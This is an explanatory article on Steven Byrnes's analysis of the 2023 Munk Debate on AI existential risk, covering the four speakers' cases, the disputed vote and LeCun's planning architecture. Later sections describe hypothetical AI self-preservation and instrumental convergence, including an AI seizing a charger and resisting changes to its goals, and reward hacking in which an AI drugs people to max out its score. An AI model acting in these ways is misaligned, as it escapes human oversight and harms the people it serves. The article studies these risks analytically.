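# Steven Byrnes's analysis of the 2023 Munk Debate on AI and existential risk

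## The debate in Toronto and the four speakers' cases

"Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes" is a blog post that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published on 27 June 2023. The post is about a public debate held in Toronto five days earlier, in which four scientists argued over whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity's survival. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

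Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, meaning possible future systems that would learn and choose actions roughly as the brain does. In the first half of the post, he lists five ways the speakers talked past each other. In the second half, he looks for the cruxes between himself and the two opponents, meaning the beliefs that, if changed, would also change a person's view on the larger question.

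Byrnes says at the start that he sides firmly with Tegmark and Bengio. In the post, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%. When a reader asked how urgent the risk was, he put it above 50% within 30 years, but added that opinions in the field range widely. He also assumes that all four speakers mostly said what they believed, which is generous because they were competing for the audience's vote.

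The debate was heated partly because of its timing. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT seven months earlier and its successor model GPT-4 three months earlier. Both are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Tegmark had helped lead a public call that spring for a pause in AI development. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just signed a second statement, which named extinction as a possible result of AI.

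### The motion and the vote

The debate filled Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023, according to *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), a page by Munk Debates, the Canadian charity that organised the event. Tegmark is a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Mitchell studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

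The resolution, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was "AI research and development poses an existential threat." It didn't specify a type of AI, a date or a probability. Without a probability, two people could both think the chance was one in ten thousand and still vote on opposite sides. This caused trouble on stage too. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later commentary, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible".

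According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the moderator Rudyard Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Such a risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. (Byrnes, like most people in AI safety, shortens the term to "x-risk".) Griffiths's interviews with the four speakers (2023), recorded before the debate, contain a looser definition, which covers the end of human civilization or damage so bad that civilization never gets back on course. Mitchell gave him a narrower one, something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". The difference matters for Tegmark's case in particular, because one of his scenarios begins with people who are alive and well but no longer in charge of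 anything.

Tegmark spoke first, then LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. Each had six minutes to speak, followed by a short rebuttal. After about 40 minutes of open discussion, each gave a closing statement. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), posted shortly before Byrnes's analysis, describes this format and gives the fullest account of the voting.

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count gave 61% for and 39% against. Munk Debates later replaced it with 64% to 36%, a net shift of three points, and declared the opponents the winners because it scores debates by the change between the two votes. A week afterwards, Munk Debates (2023) misread the net shift as the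 number of people who had switched, announcing that only 3 percent of the audience had "changed their opinions". The number who switched could have been far larger.

It is hard to infer anything about the quality of the arguments from these numbers. If the two sides were equally persuasive and 9% of each camp switched, the larger camp would lose about six points and gain about three, because it has more people to lose, and the result would be 64 to 36. The result would also be 64 to 36 if nobody changed their mind but 40% of the opponents answered the email and only 35% of the supporters did. Nobody has published how many people replied, so there is no way to distinguish these possibilities from one in which LeCun and Mitchell did argue better.

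Von Wendt suspected that the true shift was larger. He counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage in the video and got nearly a tie, but nobody knows how that small group had voted beforehand. Even an honest change of mind can be a poor guide to who argued well. One reader who replied to him had come in agreeing with LeCun and Mitchell and thought they made the best points, but moved towards Bengio, mostly because the opponents had told the reader nothing new.

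The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote about it in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023). He opposed the motion both before and after the debate. None of the four speakers convinced him, because he thought they were all too superficial, and he thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised. LeCun's request to trust the engineers made him "very nervous", though about more immediate problems than superintelligence.

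### Tegmark and Bengio for the motion

The speakers had more time in the interviews than in their six minutes on stage. Tegmark started from the idea that intelligence gives power, so people could lose power to machines much smarter than themselves. He credited this idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that a gradual loss of control was the likely outcome. Tegmark was surprised at how little anyone had done about it. He then told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three basic ways.

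One risk Tegmark describes is rogue AI, in which a system relentlessly pursues a goal that turns out not to match human goals. He expects such a system to harm people without needing to hate them, much as people who cut down a rainforest for money drive species extinct as a by-product.

Another risk is malicious use, in which the AI obeys its owner perfectly but the owner wants to do harm. Tegmark pointed to mass shooters in the United States, who want to kill as many people as they can, and asked what such a person would do with a superintelligent assistant.

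He thought the remaining route, in which AI outcompetes people, was the most obvious and the least discussed. Superhuman AI is by definition better than people at every job, so companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them. Chief executives, generals and governments then face the same pressure. Each step is voluntary and makes sense to whoever takes it, but people end up with no control and no necessary role in the economy.

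The case is hard to answer because a remedy for one danger can leave the others in place. An AI that always obeys would end the worry about rogue AI, but it would give a mass murderer a better weapon. Even if murderers couldn't get it, firms and armies would still be under pressure to delegate to it. But all three dangers require AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2023, and humans would be outcompeted only if governments let it happen. Tegmark's favourite example, which he wanted AI to follow, shows that governments can intervene. He said that biologists had agreed to ban biological weapons and had left human cloning alone, and that drug companies must persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

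Bengio put misuse first. He said that once AI that is smarter than people is easily available, it is "almost certain" that somebody with bad intentions or a poor understanding of the machine will give it instructions that lead to a major catastrophe. On this argument, the danger grows with the number of users, because it takes only one reckless user to cause a catastrophe.

Bengio's other argument concerned loss of control. Griffiths asked why a machine, which has no grudges, would ever want to harm anyone. Bengio answered that almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent pursuing it survives, so self-preservation is a useful subgoal. An agent that wants to survive has reason to control its surroundings, including people, and may therefore have reason to please or fool them. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals lead to the same subgoals.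 Bengio connected this to the alignment problem, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. He said designers can write down a goal, but what they write will differ from what they mean, and a capable system may amplify the difference.

He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He said that the AI systems of the time lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, which researchers might add in a few years or in decades. He had changed his mind about the danger only in the preceding months, after seeing what more computing power and data alone had achieved. He argued that preparation should start right away even if the threat was 20 or 30 years off, because decades of warnings about climate change had produced little action.

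Bengio's case is the least demanding of the four. It requires only that the risk be too large to ignore, so someone who doubts every particular scenario could still accept it. It also gives the least information about how large the risk is.

### LeCun and Mitchell against the motion

LeCun did not deny that superhuman AI was coming. His main point, he told Griffiths, was that safety is "just another engineering problem", like the safety of turbojets. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had a turbojet. Engineers later put enormous effort into jet engines, and passengers now board planes without a thought. In LeCun's view, people could not picture safe human-level AI for the same reason, because the design for such AI did not exist yet.

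LeCun also argued that people would have to build human-level AI deliberately and in stages, and that it would not simply emerge one day from a program somebody had left running. They would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, in a closed test environment where they could switch the systems off. If at some stage they found it impossible to make the AI safe, they would stop. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous.

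He thought the proponents were confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. He argued that humans have this urge because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, as baboons and chimpanzees did, whereas orangutans did not and have no wish to dominate anyone. In his view, designers can leave the urge out of AI. He also expected well-meaning people, who are more numerous and better funded, to have more powerful AI than malicious users.

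This is a serious argument, and it fits a familiar pattern in how technologies mature. But it depends on failures being small enough to learn from. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers could study the ones that failed. LeCun would reply that early systems will be too weak to do much harm, which is plausible but doesn't address what happens once systems are more capable. The point about domination also answers only part of Bengio's case. The subgoals Bengio describes arise because survival and control are useful, so an agent could acquire them without any ape-like desire for rank.

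LeCun made two concessions in the interview that his critics might have used more. He called the LLMs of the day "intrinsically unsafe", though he expected better designs to replace them. He also said that he had a potential solution to the safety problem, but that "we don't know if it works" because nobody had built it. *Munk Debate on AI* reports that Bengio made the general point on stage, arguing that to propose solutions is to admit "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed."

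Mitchell objected to an earlier step in the chain, saying she saw no evidence that the dangerous kind of AI was on its way. She told Griffiths that current systems have no desires or agency and are used as tools, and that people see more in them because humans readily project thoughts and goals onto anything that talks. Her example was a story she had read in the *New York Times* that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and had lied to the worker about why. Mitchell looked into it and said that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person, she said, typed everything in, prompted the model at each step and suggested the hiring site.

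She said that nobody could describe the AI of 500 years from now. She found only one of the proponents' scenarios plausible, that of a malicious user, but she doubted that AI gave such a person any new power to destroy humanity, partly because modern societies have many layers of protection.

She also argued that the fear itself does damage, because talk of extinction distorts how people think about AI and could deprive humanity of some of the technology's benefits. She added that it is "great marketing" for companies to describe their product as powerful enough to end the world. She took disinformation, bias and economic disruption seriously and wanted governments to regulate AI, but she did not consider any of these harms existential.

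Mitchell's strongest arguments were about the evidence available in 2023. The CAPTCHA story had been widely repeated, and her account of it undercuts the popular version. But Bengio had conceded that GPT-4 was not the danger, and the motion was about where research leads. Showing that present systems lack desires does not settle what later ones will be like. Her doubt about the proponents' evidence is more fundamental, because nobody had a superhuman AI to examine and the two sides never agreed on what should count as evidence about one.

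### Von Wendt's table and Bengio's correction

The two opponents rejected the motion for different and partly incompatible reasons. Von Wendt showed this in a table comparing the four speakers. He called his view of the debate "heavily biased" towards the proponents, so the entries are a critic's paraphrase. Tegmark and Bengio have a "yes" for each of the three dangers below, and the opponents' entries are roughly as follows.

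| Is there an existential risk from ... | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| malicious users? | No, the good side will have superior AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| rogue AI? | No, people will not build AI that is unsafe | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| people losing power to AI? | No, AI will stay docile and make people stronger | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |

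Von Wendt guessed that this split had helped the opponents, because LeCun could look like the moderate on the stage next to Mitchell's flat dismissal. Byrnes, who had von Wendt's comments on a draft of his post, looks for a different set of cruxes with LeCun than with Mitchell.

The table also had a row for the probability of an existential risk, where von Wendt had entered 10 to 50% as Bengio's estimate. Bengio explained in the comments that this figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI. It came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt changed the entry. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, and the difference between them is large. If superhuman AI has a 10 to 50% chance of arriving and, to pick a number, a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe once it is here, the existential risk is 2 to 10%.

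## Five ways the speakers talked past each other

The first half of Byrnes's post is about how two people can seem to disagree about one claim when each has a different claim in mind. The mix-up over Bengio's estimate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* is a small example. Byrnes blames both sides for the five confusions he lists, and one of his sharpest complaints is about Bengio.

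### Whether a risk counts if people will remove it

LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because engineers would make AI safe. Tegmark and Bengio argued that people had to admit the risk so that somebody would make AI safe. Byrnes compares this to fires in modern cities, which rarely spread because fire departments and fire codes stop them. An outside observer who takes that work as given can reasonably say that spreading fires are not much of a problem. The fire chief can't take it as given, because somebody has to do it, and so can reasonably call spreading fires an extremely serious problem.

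Suppose AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody works on safety, and safety work has a 99% chance of succeeding. The risk is 50% without the work and 0.5% with it, and a speaker who just says "the risk" could mean either.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, was more careful about this than anyone could be in six minutes on stage. He asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

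- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

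P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

where the part in square brackets is the chance of at least one of the two kinds of bad instruction, treating them as independent. With 50% for A, 30% for B, 40% for C and 80% for D, the result is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2, or about 6%. This is a fire chief's number. It describes a world that has not yet changed its rules, and Bengio wants people to look at it so that they change them. LeCun's "negligible" describes a world where the engineers have already done their work.

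One reader of Byrnes's post objected that LeCun is more like a fire chief than an outside observer, because he thinks he knows in outline how to put the fires out. On this view, LeCun finds the job easy and is arguing with a chief who finds it hard, but both would agree that a spreading fire is a big problem. Byrnes replied that if every human jumped off a cliff at the same moment, humanity would go extinct, but nobody calls this an existential risk or campaigns for a law against it, because it will never happen. He admitted that this was a parody, but he thinks LeCun sees extinction by AI in a similar way, as something people will avoid just by behaving as they normally do.

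LeCun's words fit both comparisons. He told Griffiths that making helpful machines would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project", which doesn't describe staying away from a cliff. But he came very close to the cliff argument when he said that people won't want dangerous machines, so only those with bad intentions have an incentive to build them. Byrnes considered this a minor source of confusion, and he seems right, because LeCun and Bengio would still disagree about how hard the job is even if they agreed on which risk they meant.

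### When it will arrive, and whether LLMs will get there

The motion did not specify when dangerous AI would arrive or what kind it would be, but Byrnes complains that all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing vaguely about dates and LLMs. The table gives his reading of their positions. The last column lists what each speaker told Griffiths before the debate, except for Bengio's estimate, which is from his FAQ.

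| Speaker | When, in Byrnes's reading | Role of LLMs, in Byrnes's reading | In the speaker's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years | A large part of the reason to believe this | Many people expect superhuman AI in two years, "or maybe even next year" |
| Bengio | Superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years | A large part of the reason to believe this | 5 to 20 years, as a 95% confidence interval |
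| LeCun | Human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years | None, but other research such as his own could get there | LLMs will disappear within five years, replaced by systems that can reason and plan |
| Mitchell | Dangerous AI will not arrive in the foreseeable future | None, and LeCun's research will fail too | Nobody can say what AI will be like in 500 years |

Von Wendt, who also watched the debate, recorded much the same answers on whether superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future. The least certain entry is Mitchell's view of LeCun's research. Mitchell told Griffiths that LLMs learn passively from text, and so miss what people learn by having bodies and acting on the world from infancy. LeCun also thinks LLMs lack essential parts, so her argument is no reason to expect his replacement for them to fail.

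To show that dates are beside the point, Byrnes imagines that astronomers find a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123. He says nobody would question the term "existential threat". A reader objected that NASA and the Russian, European and Chinese space agencies could each calculate the chance of an impact and publish their working, while no group of independent forecasters has that kind of credibility on AI. Another reader answered that people would still treat the meteor as an existential threat even if, until five years beforehand, astronomers could say only that they couldn't rule out a hit.

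Byrnes explained that he had meant only that "existential threat" does not imply "imminent". He is right about that, despite the objection. But the example is persuasive partly because somebody has already seen the meteor, whereas nobody has seen a superhuman AI. The longer such an AI takes to arrive, the more time there is for forecasts to go wrong or for people to find a remedy. The arrival date can therefore affect how likely the catastrophe is, even though the motion doesn't specify one.

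On the question of timing, Byrnes had "the most complaints" about people on his own side. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that nobody needs to worry about AI unless it is less than 20 years away, though Byrnes did not know whether Bengio believed this. Bengio evidently did not believe it, since he had already told Griffiths that work should start "whether it's three years or 30 years". In his FAQ, Bengio points out that people prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. According to Video Highlight, a speaker for the motion said on stage that superhuman AI could disempower people whether it came in 5, 20 or even 300 years.

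Byrnes's impression is understandable, though, because Bengio explains his change of mind by talking about dates. In the FAQ, Bengio responds to the objection that it is a waste of time to guard against AI that nobody understands yet. He says he used to think exactly this, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. His later talk, *The catastrophic risks of AI and a safer path*, also begins with the realisation that AI might take years rather than decades or centuries. A listener could conclude that the old estimate would have justified doing nothing, although Bengio's argument does not depend on short timelines.

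Byrnes cares about the difference because he doubts that LLMs will become the dangerous kind of AI. He had explained his position two months earlier in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He uses "LLM plateau-ist" to mean someone who expects LLMs to level off before they become "transformative AI", or AI that would radically change the world. Some plateau-ists think LLMs have the wrong design, and others expect data or computing power to run out first. Byrnes counts himself a plateau-ist but won't argue for it in public. If he is right about what LLMs lack, he says, spreading the idea could help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

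Byrnes is annoyed by the step from "LLMs will level off" to "there is nothing to worry about". One of his examples is an essay by the blogger Venkatesh Rao, which ends by claiming that an AI trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, but that one trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes answers that people will build the AI with the robot body sooner or later, so somebody still has to ask whether it is dangerous. Another example is Sarah Constantin's post "Why I am not an AI doomer", which Byrnes thought should have had a different title. Constantin agrees that human-level AI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denies only that it will come soon and by scaling up LLMs.

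In his view, the limits of LLMs give people more time, though possibly not much, and don't make them any safer. He felt fairly sure that transformative AI would not come in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but 10 or 20 years seemed to him long enough for researchers to invent and scale up new techniques. This reasoning works for anyone who expects other kinds of AI to follow LLMs. But LLMs still matter to the debate, because their progress was a large part of the evidence that superhuman AI was close. Showing that they are limited weakens the case for an early date, and gives anyone whose worry came mostly from ChatGPT a reason to think the danger somewhat less likely.

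In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the top of the essay saying that he basically stands by it but regrets the word "plateau". Chess programs are still improving, he writes, since the 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 one. Yet they are not going to take over the world. He says he should have written that LLMs might keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that these others are important enough to stop LLMs from ever becoming transformative.

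The new wording fits the progress since 2023 much better than "plateau" does, but it is harder to test. Everyone would have noticed a plateau, whereas even spectacular gains count against the new wording only if they come in the missing abilities, and Byrnes has never published a full account of what these are. He did make one falsifiable prediction about them in the discussion that followed, saying that LLMs will always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new type of AI.

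### Arguments that work by association

Byrnes's shortest point is about "vibes". He says both sides made real arguments, but in a way that also told the audience which side to like. He gives no example, but urges everyone to read Scott Alexander's 2014 Slate Star Codex blog post, *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments*.

Alexander starts with the arguments that philosophy textbooks describe, which are about facts, morality, or policies, which involve both. Then he asks whether the reader is pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. Most people have an answer ready, although the question isn't about any particular fact, moral principle or policy. Alexander describes this as a two-player game. One player tries to give a vague concept as much good "karma" as possible by linking it to admired people and causes, and the other tries to give it bad karma. The winner gets an advantage in every later argument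 that involves the concept, because listeners who already like it will look for reasons to agree. Alexander mentions an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his team hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". The subjects then invented convoluted arguments against any policy described with that word.

Mitchell's opening statement shows how this can happen alongside a real argument. According to Video Highlight, she compared unfounded fears about AI with unfounded speculation about vaccines, which could lead people to restrict or halt them. Her argument is that a false alarm does harm when it keeps people from something useful, but the comparison also associates Bengio and Tegmark with anti-vaccine campaigners. Replacing vaccines with LeCun's example of nuclear-powered cars would help separate the two effects. The cars were also a promising technology, but he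 thought people were right to give them up, so the argument would no longer favour Mitchell. Her version depends on everyone already knowing that the fear is unfounded, and for AI that was the question under debate.

The proponents did this too. Bengio compared AI companies to fossil fuel companies that hid the harm they were doing for the sake of profit. A company's interests can differ from society's, but that is also true of companies whose products could never kill everyone. Tegmark told Griffiths that the "denialism" about AI reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. People would accept that comparison only if they already believed the threat from AI was real.

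Byrnes used Alexander's idea himself when a reader asked whether to weigh the existential risk that AI causes against the existential risk that AI prevents. He saw no reason to merge the two into a single scale of "yay AI versus boo AI". A single net figure would not show whether both risks are high. If they are, people should look for ways to make AI safer short of giving it up forever, and ask whether anything other than AI could reduce the other dangers.

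### Sliding into policy

Byrnes thinks the speakers should have settled whether a threat exists before discussing what to do about it. He says all four speakers and the moderator kept changing the subject to policy, apparently without noticing. In public life, he says, people hear "X is a big problem" as "the government should do something aggressive about X". He gives alcoholism as a counterexample, since he thinks it is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back.

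His own position is a good illustration. He thought the risk from AI was very large, yet he was weakly against the ban on large training runs that people had recently proposed. The best-known proposal was Tegmark's open letter, which Bengio also signed and which asked AI companies to wait six months before building the next generation of models. ("Nobody paused," Bengio said later.)

*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* explains why Byrnes opposes a pause on giant training runs. Developers can improve AI by training bigger models or by finding better algorithms. If dangerous AI will come from scaled-up LLMs, a pause probably helps. Byrnes expects it to come from better algorithms, and he thinks that with good enough ones, a model no bigger than GPT-4, or even a much smaller one, could be dangerous. He guesses that scaling and algorithm research compete with each other, so that blocking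 scaling would speed up algorithm research. He would rather persuade researchers to stop publishing the ideas that matter most, though he doubts this would gain much time.

Byrnes says the competition between scale and algorithms is only a guess. Companies that train giant models also employ many of the people who look for better algorithms, so a ban that cut the companies' income could slow both scaling and research on better algorithms. Even if his guess is wrong, his example shows that people who believe in the threat can disagree about policy, since Byrnes, Tegmark and Bengio all thought the threat was real but disagreed about the pause.

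Keeping policy out of the debate altogether is harder than Byrnes suggests. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what governments do, so a forecast has to include some guess about their behaviour. Tegmark's scenario in which AI outcompetes people assumes that governments let it happen, and LeCun is confident partly because he expects society not to deploy what it cannot make safe. Policy belongs in the debate when a speaker uses it to predict what will happen. It may also affect what counts as a threat, since the motion didn't specify a probability and people usually demand less evidence for an easy precaution than for a burdensome one.

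In von Wendt's table, LeCun's reason against taking existential risk seriously is that too much caution stifles innovation, and Mitchell's is that doing so takes attention away from present harms. Both would be real drawbacks, but they would be just as real if the danger were large, so they don't show that it is small.

Organisers can also avoid the problem by choosing a motion about policy. Tegmark debated whether to ban superintelligence in Doom Debates' 2025 *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. In Toronto, LeCun used part of his opening statement to argue for open-source AI, which would have made a good motion for a separate debate.

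### The claim that existential risk is a distraction

Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. In her closing statement, according to Video Highlight, she criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, for playing down misinformation and bias compared with the idea of AI taking over. The opponents also pointed out that resources are limited.

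Byrnes dislikes the argument that concern about future AI risks distracts from present harms. He replies that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, so that climate change distracts from obesity and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He writes that when he meets somebody who works on nuclear disarmament, his reaction is to thank them. He also argues that present and future problems with AI overlap. He thinks the difficulty of inspecting a huge trained model to see what it is doing worsens the problems of both social media algorithms and out-of-control AI. Bengio, who had worked on discrimination and other present harms for years, likewise argues in his FAQ for a single set of rules, centred on human rights, to cover all of AI's harms.

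Byrnes also replies that the argument assumes the motion is false. He believes AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction in the next 50 years, in which case it deserves attention even if that takes some away from other serious problems. It would deserve none if the chance were "1-in-a-gazillion", so somebody has to work out the probability before deciding.

A reader who agreed with much of the post objected to the first of these replies. The reader wrote that priorities matter a great deal, and that a government would be making a terrible mistake if it spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. This criticism is fair, because thanking everyone who works on a good cause, though kind, doesn't help anyone decide how to divide a budget.

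Byrnes answered with a longer passage from an earlier exchange with the neuroscientist Blake Richards. In it, he grants that trade-offs are real, since someone who gives a tenth of their income to climate change has nothing left for heart disease. People who want to choose on principle have to do cause prioritization, which means estimating and comparing how much good each option would do. Byrnes calls this a "horrific minefield", because it involves questions such as when human-level AI will arrive and how many suffering chickens are as bad as one suffering human. He notes that people who attempt it very often put AI safety near the top.

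Byrnes gives an example in which out-of-control AI has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people within 20 years, while simpler AI is certain to worsen inequality and erode democratic norms within a year. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, so a risk-neutral comparison favours working on the AI that might kill everyone, even if inequality feels more urgent. Byrnes then imagines Richards protesting that the 10% is absurd, and replies that they have found what they actually disagree about.

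He had left all this out of the post because he didn't think Mitchell was trying to do cause prioritization. On reflection, he suspected that the argument was partly political, because promoting a cause raises the status of the people associated with it and lowers the status of others. He offered no evidence that this was Mitchell's motive, and she had given a good reason for her argument, that attention is scarce. Another reader raised a more useful question, wishing somebody had asked Mitchell which policies against existential risk would interfere with policies against present harms. If few would, the distraction is small whatever the probability of existential catastrophe.

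So the dispute depends on more than the size of the probability, which Byrnes suggests is all that matters. It also depends on whether attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other, and on how much an extra dollar or year of work would lower the risk. But the probabilities at issue were so far apart that the difference would outweigh most of these considerations. Byrnes gives 10% within 50 years as a lower bound that he thought sufficient for the argument, and above 50% within 30 years as his answer "if you force me to pick a number". According to von Wendt, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping everybody out. Byrnes cites *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, which estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people, 100,000 times fewer than the 800 million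 in Byrnes's example.

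## The disagreement with LeCun over how to make human-level AI safe

LeCun and Byrnes both think that human-level AI is possible, that LLMs will not get there, and that the design that does will borrow from the brain. Yet LeCun puts the existential risk from AI as low as that of an asteroid strike. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes traces their disagreement mostly to LeCun's belief that he knows, at least in outline, how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks an AI built to that outline would pursue its own interests and not care what happened to people.

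Byrnes later told a reader that even the phrase "knows in outline" might give the wrong impression, because LeCun seems to consider alignment a very easy problem with an obvious answer. LeCun, however, told Griffiths that he had thought about the question a lot and that nobody had built his solution yet, though he still concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

### Why LeCun expects safe AI

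LeCun told Griffiths that he expects engineers to build AI in steps and drop any design they can't make safe. He doesn't think a wish to dominate comes with intelligence, even in humans, since the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. He also expects good people to have more powerful AI than bad people.

His example of the last point was social media, where companies use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that in 2018 Facebook took down about 40% of hateful content before users saw it. By early 2022 the company reported 95.6%, and Dawid and LeCun credit better AI for the whole improvement.

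These arguments don't explain what would make a human-level AI obey. For that, LeCun relies on a design he published a year before the debate in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he describes as a position paper. The AI in this design chooses what to do as follows:

1. A perception module turns input from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0].
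2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. A world model, which has learned how the world behaves, predicts the state that each action leads to: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it would be for the AI, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down, going back through the earlier steps as often as it needs to.
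6. The AI carries out the first action or first few actions, looks at the world again and starts over.

A kitchen robot that considered reaching across a lit stove would predict a burnt hand, rate that outcome as bad and choose another route. Dawid and LeCun point out that it never has to burn itself to learn this, unlike an AI that learns by trial and error.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

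C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed module that scores how bad the current situation is. It is a weighted sum of separate drives, and LeCun's examples include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company. TC is the "critic", which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost a while later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. The robot can thus learn to recognize that a low battery far from the charger is bad before the battery runs out.

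This design helps explain LeCun's confidence. The world model can be extremely capable without having any goals, because all the AI's goals come from the cost module. He says the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the AI can't drift towards bad behaviour. In Meta AI's earlier summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the intrinsic cost also covers breaches of hard-coded behavioural rules.

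But the intrinsic cost is not entirely fixed, because another module, the "configurator", sets the AI up for each task and can change the weights on the drives. Even a permanent drive towards empathy has no effect if its weight is zero. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator as an open question.

### Drives that reward escaping human control

Byrnes works on brain-like AI and accepts much of this design. He thinks it could lead to kind AI if somebody first solves a hard problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), published about six weeks before the debate, he argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

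He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery counts as hunger and the AI predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them or, better, to get somewhere it can recharge without asking. If people might hurt it, fail to protect it from harm, or not give it enough new and interesting things to do, it has a reason to take control of its situation.

This is the instrumental convergence that Bengio described to Griffiths. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip about it, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," and adds that an AI would have reason to stop people from changing its goals.

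An example with made-up numbers shows how it could arise in LeCun's design. Suppose a dead battery has a cost of 100 and the AI estimates a 10% chance that people will let the battery die, so relying on them has an expected cost of 10. If the effort of seizing a charger has a cost of 2, the actor will choose to seize it unless the social drives add a cost of more than 8 for upsetting people. The AI would do this without an ape's desire for rank, so LeCun's point about domination doesn't rule it out.

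Designers could leave out the three drives, but Byrnes thinks the AI may not work at all without curiosity. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, lead to the same subgoals. Another suggestion is to treat the AI well, as people do with good employees. Byrnes answers that most employees also have built-in drives towards kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but they don't become kind when people treat them well.

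### A score built from five ratings

A lot therefore depends on the social drives. LeCun suggests that the AI could feel good when it interacts with people, receives praise or perceives joy nearby, and bad when people are in pain. He describes this in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how it would work.

In his version, workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame out of ten on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. The first four ratings raise the combined score and the fifth lowers it. A neural network learns to predict this score, and engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score means a low cost.

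Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it again and again. With equal weights, the score is

10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40

An ordinary day with a family might get 6 for interaction, 5 for joy, 8 for company, 2 for praise and 2 for pain, which makes 19 in this illustrative rating. Changing the weights wouldn't help much, because the drugged people get the best possible rating on every question and no ordinary day can beat that.

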